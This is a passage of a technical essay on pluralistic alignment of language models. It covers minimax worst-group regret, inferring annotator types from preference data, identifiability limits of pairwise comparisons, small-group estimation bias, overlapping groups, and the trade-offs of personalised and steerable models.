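The rule picks Q when group A is whole and R when A is split. If the policy may randomise, the best lottery for the whole group picks Q with probability 7/8 and P with probability 1/8. Splitting A replaces Q with R in that lottery and raises the smallest achievable worst-group regret from 2.625 to 3.5. The old lottery left A1 with a regret of 5.25, which was hidden in group A's average.

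The division matters only if it follows people's tastes. If a coin toss had split group A, both halves would value Q at about 7 and Q would still win. If a developer put everybody in one group, that group's regret would be the shortfall in average utility, so the rule would pick P, as averaging does. Minimax regret can therefore select P, Q or R for the same people with the same utilities, so unlike averaging over people, it isn't a complete rule until someone has defined the groups.

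### Who gains from a split

Splitting group A raises A1's utility from 4 to 6 and lowers A2's from 10 to 6, so A1 has reason to demand separate recognition and A2 to resist it. Often a whole group can gain by separating out the members with the strongest preferences. Suppose 100 people prefer response X to Y, ten by 10 and 90 by 1, and an opposing group prefers Y by 3. The 100 prefer X by 1.9 on average, so the best lottery chooses X 39% of the time (1.9/(1.9 + 3)). If the ten form their own group, X's share rises to 77% (10/(10 + 3)). The 90 also benefit from the split because they prefer X too.

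Leaving lukewarm members out of a group's average gives the group an advantage, so a developer who lets organisations propose groups should expect proposals for small, passionate ones.

Treating each person as a group would avoid disputes over where to draw group boundaries, but in a large population the result may hardly depend on what most people want. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10 and, for each of five responses, at least one person values that response at 10 and the other four at 0. The lottery that minimizes the largest regret then gives each response a fifth of the time, and the largest regret is 8. This lottery would still be best if a million other people all preferred the same response, because no one's regret under it can exceed 8.

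A developer thus needs groups of intermediate size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that very fine clusters contain too few comparisons each, while coarse ones can hide disagreement. Its method avoids explicit clusters, but worst-group regret requires groups.

### Inferring types from choices

Since demographic traits predict little of what people want, a developer may prefer to infer groups from people's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data that come from several unlabelled sources. It combines easily with DPO, because a policy πₖ for type k implies a probability for every choice. If an annotator picks response y from those shown, that probability is

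Pₖ(y) = exp(β log[πₖ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]) / (sum of the same expression over all the responses shown)

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer fixes a number of types K and then alternates between two steps. One step uses the current policies to estimate the probability γᵢₖ that annotator i belongs to type k:

γᵢₖ = qₖ · ∏ⱼ Pₖ(cᵢⱼ) / Σₗ qₗ · ∏ⱼ Pₗ(cᵢⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is annotator i's jth choice and qₖ is the estimated share of annotators of type k. The other step sets qₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators and retrains each πₖ by DPO, weighting annotator i's comparisons by γᵢₖ.

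For example, suppose there are two equally common types of annotator. When choosing between two answers, the first type picks the more formal one 70% of the time, and the second type picks it 40% of the time. An annotator who makes one choice and picks the formal answer has a 64% probability of belonging to the first type. If the annotator makes five choices and picks the formal answer in four of them, the probability is 82%. The method keeps these probabilities instead of assigning each person to one type, so an ambiguous annotator contributes a little to every policy.

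The result depends on where the procedure starts. In the algorithm as printed, all K policies begin as copies of π₀, so they all assign the same probability to any given choice. Every γᵢₖ then equals 1/K, and all the policies receive the same training. Apart from random variation in training, they would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from clusters found by K-means, a simpler method. They warn that EM is still sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a poor solution.

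The formula for γᵢₖ also assumes that the prompts an annotator sees are independent of the annotator's type. Random assignment guarantees this, but people who use a chatbot choose their own prompts. If one type mostly asks about programming, the topic is evidence of type that the formula leaves out.

On the simulated survey data, with 32 choices per user, the inferred types added little accuracy. Averaged over the four countries, pooled DPO predicted 73.0% of choices, and the best policy for each country predicted 73.5%. Policies trained on the true country labels predicted 74.0%, so even knowing the groups perfectly added only one percentage point over pooled DPO.

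Chidambaram and colleagues chose K, the number of types, by trying several values on validation data, and settled on four for both datasets. They acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum. If so, K has no true value, and choosing it is another way of deciding how to divide people into groups.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

More annotators don't always make hidden types easier to find. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and let b be the list of weights. (Chidambaram and colleagues call it β, which here is the weight on the KL penalty.) Half of the population has weights b and the other half has −b, so they disagree about everything. If the first half prefers one response to another by d, the share of people who choose it is

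½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

Every comparison comes out 50–50, whatever b is. A population that cares about nothing would give the same data.

Partial cancellation is just as misleading. If 60% of people have weights b and 40% have −b, the first response wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2σ(d). If 20% have weights b and the other 80% are indifferent, it wins with the same probability. A policy that follows b leaves 40% of the first population with a large regret, but nobody in the second population has any regret. With only one comparison per person, the developer can't determine which population is real, however many people are sampled.

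A choice among three responses breaks the symmetry. If the half with weights b gives the three responses rewards of d, 0 and −d, the other half gives them −d, 0 and d.

| d | First response wins against any other | Middle response chosen from all three | Each outer response chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 49% |

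The more strongly the two halves disagree, the less often anyone picks the middle response. This is because the chance p of choosing a response has a second derivative of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) with respect to its reward. The second derivative is zero at p = ½, the chance when two responses are equally good, but not at p = ⅓, the chance when three are. For small differences in reward, pairwise choices therefore reveal only people's average preference, while ternary choices also reveal how widely preferences vary around it.

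The general result comes from economists who study how consumers choose among products. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choice probabilities can determine the whole distribution of b, with no assumption about its shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, it has four conditions:

- The distribution of b doesn't have extremely heavy tails. Formally, if mₗ is the average of the lth power of b's length, every mₗ is finite and the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
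- The responses' features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- The features of the responses a person sees are independent of that person's b.
- Each choice is among at least three responses.

One choice per person is then enough if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem does not give the number of people a developer needs in practice, and it covers only rewards that are linear in known features.

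Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on the personality data described earlier, with one choice per simulated user. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

| Training | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM with ternary choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
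| EM with binary choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

As the theory predicts, binary choices worked about as well as ternary ones for the third personality, which has no opposite to cancel it, and much less well for the other two. But ternary choices gave only a modest part of the benefit of using the true labels. Part of their gain over binary choices may also come from having more data, since choosing one of three responses ranks it above two others. The theorem's conditions also don't quite hold in this test, because each phrase scores −1, 0 or 1 on a single trait, so the features don't vary continuously.

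### Longer rankings and repeated questions

Three responses may not be enough if rewards aren't tied to known features. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers types that may assign any reward to each response, and annotators who rank m responses. It adapts an earlier theorem to show that some mixtures of K types can't be told apart when m is at most 2K − 1, so two types would need rankings of at least four responses. In the paper's example, half of the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of them, the data look the same as if the two rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of three can't show whether the people who put A before B also put C before D. The theorem of Fox and colleagues avoids this problem because one set of weights governs a person's choices among all possible responses.

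Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by generating extra responses with the untrained model and placing them at the bottom. They then assign each ranking to a type and compare these assignments with the true types.

| Data | Number of types | EM-DPO | MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 26.9% | 70.9% |
| Persona | 12 | 18.3% | 57.1% |

The EM method of Chidambaram and colleagues did little better than guessing when there were four types. The test put it at a disadvantage, however, because Li and colleagues classified each ranking separately, whereas EM can combine all of one annotator's choices. The "types" in UltraFeedback were also criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, not groups of people. MoPLEx assumes that the generated responses are worse, although no annotator judged them. A reward model's scores supported this in over 81% of cases, but if a minority would have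 preferred one of those responses, the method records the opposite.

Asking each person several questions also reveals types. With linear rewards, a person's answers determine b if the comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features. Realistic reward models have very many features, so each person would have to answer many questions. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must repeat the same comparison before the developer can rank responses by average utility. This matters within every group whose members disagree, because regret is a difference in average utility.

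If a person picks y₁ in W of n repetitions, one of their methods estimates that person's utility gap, in Bradley–Terry units, as

(1 + ½ + … + 1/W) − (1 + ½ + … + 1/(n − W))

where an empty sum counts as zero. The error in this estimate's average shrinks exponentially as n grows. If the smallest difference in average utility between any two options is Δ, the required number of repetitions grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this rate. The simplest alternative, which limits each person's estimate to the range of possible gaps and then averages, can need on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions.

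In the earlier case, where 70% of users prefer y₁ by 1 and 30% prefer y₂ by 3, pooling wrongly favours y₁. This estimator ranks y₂ first only from the eighth repetition, and few datasets repeat questions anywhere near that often. Aiyer and Shao cite the comparison site LM Arena, which had fewer than three votes per user in January 2024. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it and so appear far more certain than they are.

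*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can noticeably improve training. With complete feedback from every type of annotator, training can reach the best policy, but the paper proves that no DPO-style direct loss does so while using data efficiently.

### When the worst-off group is a small sample

As explained earlier, noise inflates the estimated ceiling of a group with few ratings. Even without that bias, noise can decide which group looks worst off. Suppose ten groups all have a true regret of 1. Nine contain 400 annotators each and the tenth contains 9. If individual regrets have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.1 for each large group's estimate and 0.67 for the small group's. The largest of the nine large groups' estimates will average about 1.15. The small group's estimate will exceed all nine about 41%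 of the time, averaging about 1.6 when it does. Training will then favour nine people who are no worse off than anyone else. Even if their true regret were only 0.5, they would appear to be the worst-off group about one time in six.

Generating more answers from the model doesn't solve this, because the error comes from what the developer has learned about the nine people. The error stays the same from round to round, so a method that accumulates regrets keeps adding weight to the same group.

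Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every measure they examined of how much a model's performance varies between groups. For the variance, they give the exact relation:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed accuracies would have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the best and worst groups would typically seem about 28 points apart. Bootstrapping, the usual way to measure uncertainty, adds a second round of noise by resampling the data, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both rounds of noise, the intervals contained it 99.7% of the time.

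No such exact correction exists for worst-group regret. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that the largest sample average overestimates the largest true average, and that no unbiased estimator of the latter exists. A developer can instead pull each estimate towards the overall average, and pull noisy estimates further. If true regrets vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.3, the small group's estimate of 1.6 would fall to about 1.1, while a large group's 1.15 would hardly change. But an accurate estimate of 2 for the small group would also fall, to about 1.2. The correction therefore stops a small group from steering training by chance, but delays help to a small group that needs it. Dropping small groups from the analysis is worse, as Lum and colleagues point out, because it may further marginalise already marginalised people.

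Small groups can also look better off than they are. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, 2019) shows that a large network can fit its training data perfectly. The worst group's training loss is then zero, so a worst-group method has nothing to correct, but the network still fails on new examples from some groups. Strong regularisation, such as stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

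Errors in inferred types can also hide regret. Suppose two equally common types each prefer a different response by 4, and the model always gives the first type's favourite. The second type has a regret of 4. If EM places 80% of people correctly, the second inferred group is 20% first-type people, so its measured regret is only 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. If EM places people at random, the measured regret is zero. A developer may therefore see low worst-group regret because the clustering failed. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) bounds how far a fairness guarantee can fail for the true groups when it holds for the mislabelled ones. It also describes a correction that needs a small sample with both true and noisy group labels.

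### Overlapping groups

Worst-group regret takes a maximum over whatever groups the developer lists, so a person can belong to several of them. Choosing the list is difficult. Suppose young women and older men prefer one response by 4, and older women and young men prefer the other by 4. If all four combinations are equally common, then women, men, young people and older people are each indifferent on average. A developer who lists only those four groups will measure no regret under any policy, although half the population loses 4 whichever response the model gives.

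Treating every combination of groups separately soon leaves too few people in each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that K overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations. With ten yes-or-no traits, Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would average 3.5 per combination. Brodkey and colleagues' method, which gives different groups different answers, instead works directly with the overlapping groups. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest, so a developer can include many groups more easily than tiny ones.

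### Where to spend a labelling budget

If labels are collected in proportion to population, the smallest groups supply the fewest, though worst-group regret may depend most on those groups. With 1,000 labels and the shares of the running example, A would supply 700 and C only 100, so C's estimates would have a standard error 2.6 times as large as A's if individuals varied equally in both groups. Collecting equal numbers from each group would remove that difference. Starting with equal numbers and then collecting more labels from the groups that could plausibly have the largest regret would be better still.

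Ding and colleagues decide which individual comparisons to buy when a language model labels the rest. Let p be that model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first response, and μ the average prediction of several other models. The estimated error of the model's label is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If both p and μ are 0.9, s is 0.09. If p is 0.9 but μ is 0.5, s is 0.41, so the method favours cases where the labelling model is confident and the others are not. It buys the label that would raise welfare most. This gain is roughly proportional to s, the person's weight, and the priority described earlier for people whose labels are least accurate so far. The method then updates that priority and chooses again. Ding and colleagues prove that buying one label at a time this way exactly maximises estimated welfare. Models trained on AI labels alone predicted less accurately than models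 trained on true labels alone. Buying true labels for 20% of the comparisons, with priority for a target group and for poorly represented people, closed 75 to 86% of that gap in accuracy.

A group's regret could replace label accuracy in such a method, but the developer would need to estimate that regret before buying the labels. Learning about groups through live use also means that some users see poor answers. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, study how to divide the experimenting among groups to minimize the largest cumulative loss any group suffers during learning. Their algorithm gives more of the experimenting to groups for which the uncertain options are nearly as good as the best one. However, they assume that an option is equally good for every group that can use it. This may hold for factual accuracy, but not for the matters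 of taste on which groups differ.

The method of Ding and colleagues can fail when all the models reproduce the same false stereotype about a group, because their predictions will agree and s will be small. With p and μ both at 0.9 and a true chance of 0.1, the estimated error is 0.09 and the real one is 0.73, so the method would rarely ask the people whose choices the models predict worst. A developer can guard against this by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons within every group.

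## Does a model that adapts to its user still need the rule?

So far, every policy has treated all users alike, so helping one group usually meant giving another less. A model with information about its user can avoid much of this conflict. In the simplest case, given by Brodkey and colleagues, two equally common groups want opposite responses, each worth 1 to the group that wants it and 0 to the other. Any lottery that is the same for every user gives an average utility of 1/2. A model that has each user's group as an input can give everyone the response they want, for an average of 1. In the running example, such a model would give P to group A, T to B and S to C, so every group would reach its ceiling and have zero regret.

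### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model answers from the perspective it is given, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

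The table shows how each would affect regret in the running example, assuming that people name their own group's favourite and that reading several answers lowers every user's utility by 1 unit. When the steerable model mistakes a user's group, it picks one of the other two groups at random.

| Policy | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared lottery under minimax regret | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
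| Distributional: P 70%, T 20%, S 10% | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Overton: P, S and T in one answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steerable, always right about the group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable, right 80% of the time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Matching the population amounts to a random dictatorship in which everyone has an equal chance of choosing. It does worse than the best shared lottery for the worst-off group and on average (6.2 against 6.6), because it never picks a compromise, such as Q, that is nobody's first choice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend such matching mainly for simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey. Ordinary post-training seems to make models match the population less closely. In their tests, the distance between the answers of the language model Gemma 7B and those of American survey respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, where 0 is a perfect match.

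An Overton answer doesn't require the model to know anything about the user, but it suits only some requests. A reply about car-free streets can present three positions, but if some users want a brief reply and others want a detailed one, a single reply can't be both. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if an Overton answer includes positions that don't deserve a place. In their definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. The second test could exclude a small group's answer, and that group's regret would then remain.

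Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures for such answers. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people support. Even at 90% coverage, all the missing views could belong to one group. The four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria all used whole populations, and none checked coverage for particular countries or subgroups. Earlier systems produced such answers by combining several specialised models, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so.

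A steerable model can remove all regret between groups if it steers correctly. With the errors assumed in the table, it must guess right more than 65% of the time to have a lower worst-group regret than the best shared lottery. Below that, group A would be better off if the model ignored its guesses.

### Learning for overlapping groups

If every user belongs to exactly one group, a developer can train a separate policy for each group. But a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to at least three groups and can receive only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues designed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for users who belong to several groups. It applies to one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. The developer names the groups in advance and can see which ones each user belongs to, for instance from account settings, but each user makes only one comparison.

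1. Give every group a "specialist", which is a lottery over the responses, and a weight. All the specialists start from the same reference lottery.
2. When a user arrives, mix the specialists of that user's groups according to their weights. This mixture is the current policy for the user.
3. Ask the user to compare two responses. In the active version of the method, one comes from the current policy and the other is drawn at random from the rest.
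4. Give the winner a positive score in proportion to the loser's probability under the current policy, and the loser a negative score in proportion to the winner's. The current policy's own average score is then exactly zero.
5. Raise the weight of each of the user's specialists whose average score is positive, and lower the weight of those whose average is negative. Also shift these specialists' lotteries towards the winner, without letting them move too far from the reference lottery.
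6. After the last user, average the policies from all the rounds.

Suppose the current policy gives each of two responses half the time, and the user picks the first. The first response scores 0.5 and the second scores −0.5. A specialist that gives the first response 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains weight. One that gives it 20% of the time averages −0.3 and loses weight.

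Each group's benchmark is the fixed lottery that would be best for its members, which serves as the ceiling. All the groups can reach their benchmarks at once, even when they overlap. A policy that gave each combination of groups its own best lottery would do at least as well for every group as any fixed lottery, because no combination would be worse off. A rule such as minimax regret therefore has no conflict to settle. The difficulty is learning such a policy when many combinations contain hardly anyone.

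Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the guarantee holds for every group at once. If a group's members compared the finished policy with any allowed fixed lottery, the lottery's share of wins minus its share of losses would be at most about

constant × √[(m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T·pₖ)]

for m responses, K groups, T users and a group with a share pₖ of the population. Here τ is the limit on the KL distance from the reference lottery, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, each group's distortion then approaches at most the level that Nash learning guarantees for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means that it loses nothing.

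### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, and measured the results on people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people who differed in age, background and taste in writing, and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

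| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone left the worst-off group worse off than random choice did. They moved towards what most people liked, while older, female and less expert drinkers tended to want something else. Letting these two methods move further from the reference lottery increased worst-group distortion even more. GLHF with groups improved on random choice, but only reduced worst-group distortion from 1.12 to 1.08.

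For the whole population, distortion was 0.99 under GLHF and 1.01 under Nash learning. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark gives everyone the same lottery. Knowing the groups raised average utility by only about 1%, and mostly helped the people whose tastes differed from the majority's. The researchers chose some of the groups because their members disagreed with the rest of the population, so arbitrary groups would probably gain less.

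The theorem doesn't explain these results. With about 3,000 training users, four coffees and 95% confidence, its full formula gives a limit of 0.85 for the whole population and more than 2.5 for people over 45. No lottery can win by a margin of more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the older group at this sample size.

### Why a ratio is not a regret

Distortion is a ratio, so it corresponds to relative regret. A distortion of 1.28 means the group gets 78% of its benchmark, a relative regret of 22%. At 1.08, the relative regret is about 7%. In the running example, group A would lose 5 units at a distortion of 2, and group C would lose 2.

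Like relative regret, distortion depends on which rating counts as zero utility. Suppose a group's best lottery has an average rating of 3.4 and the policy achieves 3.0. Distortion is 2.4/2.0 = 1.20 if a rating of 1 counts as zero utility, as in the coffee study, but 3.4/3.0 = 1.13 if utility equals the rating.

GLHF also tries to bring every group close to its own benchmark, rather than finding the group with the largest shortfall and improving its position. A group that isn't the worst off therefore still has a guarantee. Minimax regret guarantees such a group only that its regret is no larger than the worst-off group's.

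When groups overlap, a model can do worse for the whole population than for any one group. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common kinds of user who all want the same response. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second kind gets the response, each group's distortion is 2 but the whole population's is 3, because the satisfied users count in both groups.

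### Adapting to individuals

Since much of the disagreement lies within demographic groups, adapting to individuals could remove regret that group labels can't. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everyone, and the weights w describe the individual. The developer learns the features from comparisons marked with the annotator who made them. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which is easy and needs few examples.

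Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. The 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given ten of the person's choices in the prompt. Newer models may do better, and real tastes are probably easier to guess than these simulated ones.

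Their theory also shows that more comparisons from the same annotators can't replace more annotators. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the error bound is lowest when each comes from a new person. The earlier finding that single comparisons can hide opposing types still holds, because the bound concerns how well training results carry over to new people, not whether the data contain enough information to tell people apart. A developer therefore needs many annotators and at least several comparisons from each.

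Other methods describe each user by a hidden (latent) variable. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a probability distribution over this variable from the user's past comparisons, and makes both the reward and the policy depend on the variable. The method can also choose the most informative questions to ask a new user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the variable more influence when the evidence about the user is stronger, which should limit the harm from wrong guesses.

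*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward models without information about individual annotators. For any two responses, the share of models that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between these shares, and a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to reduce it to ε. Each new model learns to correct the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the annotators better than any single model that always ranks the same response in each pair first.

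A developer can use such an ensemble for all three kinds of pluralism, by showing several policies' answers together, letting the user pick a policy, or drawing one at random. But the models don't correspond to real groups, because many different populations would produce the same shares, so the regret calculated for one of these models may not match any real group's regret.

### How well can models be steered to a group?

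The easiest way to steer a model is to describe the user's group in the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a change in the answers doesn't show that the model is closer to the group's views. The proper test is to measure how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, with and without the description, and recent results are poor by that test.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the ratings of 23 open-weight models with those of real annotators on three subjective tasks. Without demographic descriptions, the models best reproduced the ratings of White, college-educated annotators. Adding them moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially in ratings of offensiveness. Combining several attributes made this worse. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), steering reward models towards 180 demographic groups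 had small effects, and most of the models matched the groups better without steering. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that two of five models, when asked to answer as members of a group, gave answers further from the group's real opinions than random answers would be.

Other studies disagree about how strongly a description affects the answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) finds that replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, with race having the weakest effect. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds strong stereotyping. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. The results may differ because models react strongly to political labels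 and weakly to racial ones, but the studies also used different models and measures.

Stereotyping doesn't always increase group regret. Suppose 60% of a group prefer a formal answer and 40% an informal one, all equally strongly. A model that always gives this group formal answers exaggerates the difference between groups, but this policy is also the best for the group on average. The group therefore has no regret, even though 40% of its members never get the answer they prefer.

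Steering in the wrong direction increases group regret. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups. In the first group, 80% of people prefer option A to option B, and in the second group, 20% do. A model that chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% of the time for the second still chooses A half the time overall, which matches the share of the whole population that prefers A. If getting the preferred option is worth 1 to each person, each group's regret is 0.48, compared with 0.30 if the model tossed a coin for everyone.

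Training may work better than prompting. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that prompts may trigger only surface associations with a group, and suggests that fine-tuning on the group's own data could be more stable. Until fine-tuning proves reliable, it seems better to steer the model by asking users what kind of answer they want, or by learning from their choices, than by telling it their race or age.

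### Where users still share one behaviour

Even a model that adapts perfectly needs a default for users it knows nothing about. Suppose someone in group B asks 100 questions and the model has learned what they want after 30. This user's average regret over all 100 questions is 2.1 if the default is P, and 0.8 if the default is the best lottery under minimax regret. The choice of rule still matters, though less than it would without adaptation.

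Choosing the default by averaging also requires knowing each group's share of unidentified users, which may differ from its share of all users if some groups disclose less about themselves. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it doesn't use group sizes.

Users also share the limits on steering. Sorensen and colleagues say that someone has to decide which attributes users may choose, and give hate speech as an example of what a developer might exclude. Developers can't use worst-group regret to make this decision, because the ceilings already leave out whatever they exclude. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than adapting on highly contested issues, but notes that apparently neutral answers can also hide bias.

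Some outputs have several readers. A school that asks a model for a letter to all its parents needs one text, even if the model could tailor a letter to each family. The developer can have the model write a consensus statement or combine drafts from several perspectives, but then has to decide how much each perspective counts.

In other cases, the people most affected are not the users. Someone who uses a model to screen job applicants, moderate a forum or allocate kidneys may have clear preferences, but satisfying them doesn't settle what the applicants, forum members or patients are owed. The groups whose regret counts should include these people, even if they never use the model. For moderation, Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling a jury of people with different views, which could give extra representation to those who suffer the most harassment. The developer would still have to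 choose a rule for combining the jurors' judgements.

A developer can partly put off choosing an aggregation rule. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of many aggregation rules. People can then compare policies instead of committing to a formula in advance. But whoever has to produce a single letter or ranking must still pick one policy.

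### What adaptation puts at risk

Personalisation removes one kind of manipulation. Under a shared policy, group C could gain by exaggerating how much it valued response U. If each user has a separate policy, exaggerating changes only that user's own answers, so the user gains nothing from it.

Adapting to each user also makes it easier for the operator to manipulate users. Weights that record which answers a person likes may also reveal which arguments or flattery would work on them. Regret learned from approval wouldn't reveal the problem, because a user who always approves of flattery appears to be perfectly served. Models of groups carry a similar risk. *Readable, Faithful, Used* warns that simulated opinions could be passed off as representative public opinion.

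Adaptation may also deepen divisions. If two groups each see only their favourite answer to a political question, both have zero regret, but neither learns why the other disagrees. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps its ensembles small partly to avoid echo chambers. The risk seems slight when a model adapts its tone, length or level of detail. On contested moral and political questions, an Overton answer satisfies users somewhat less but shows them the alternatives.

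How much privacy users lose depends on what information the model needs. A request for short answers reveals very little, while weights inferred from hundreds of choices could reveal a person's religion or politics. Barreto and colleagues' design could reduce this risk by letting a user's own device learn and keep the individual weights while the developer trains the shared features. GLHF requires information about people's groups both in training and in use. For coffee, that information raised average utility by about 1%, which is a weak reason to collect everyone's age and sex, although the groups that disagreed with the majority gained more.

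Some people have good reason not to tell a company about their religion, health or sexuality, and they may belong to the minorities that a shared model serves worst. If they keep this information private, a model that adapts well to everyone else will still give them its default responses.
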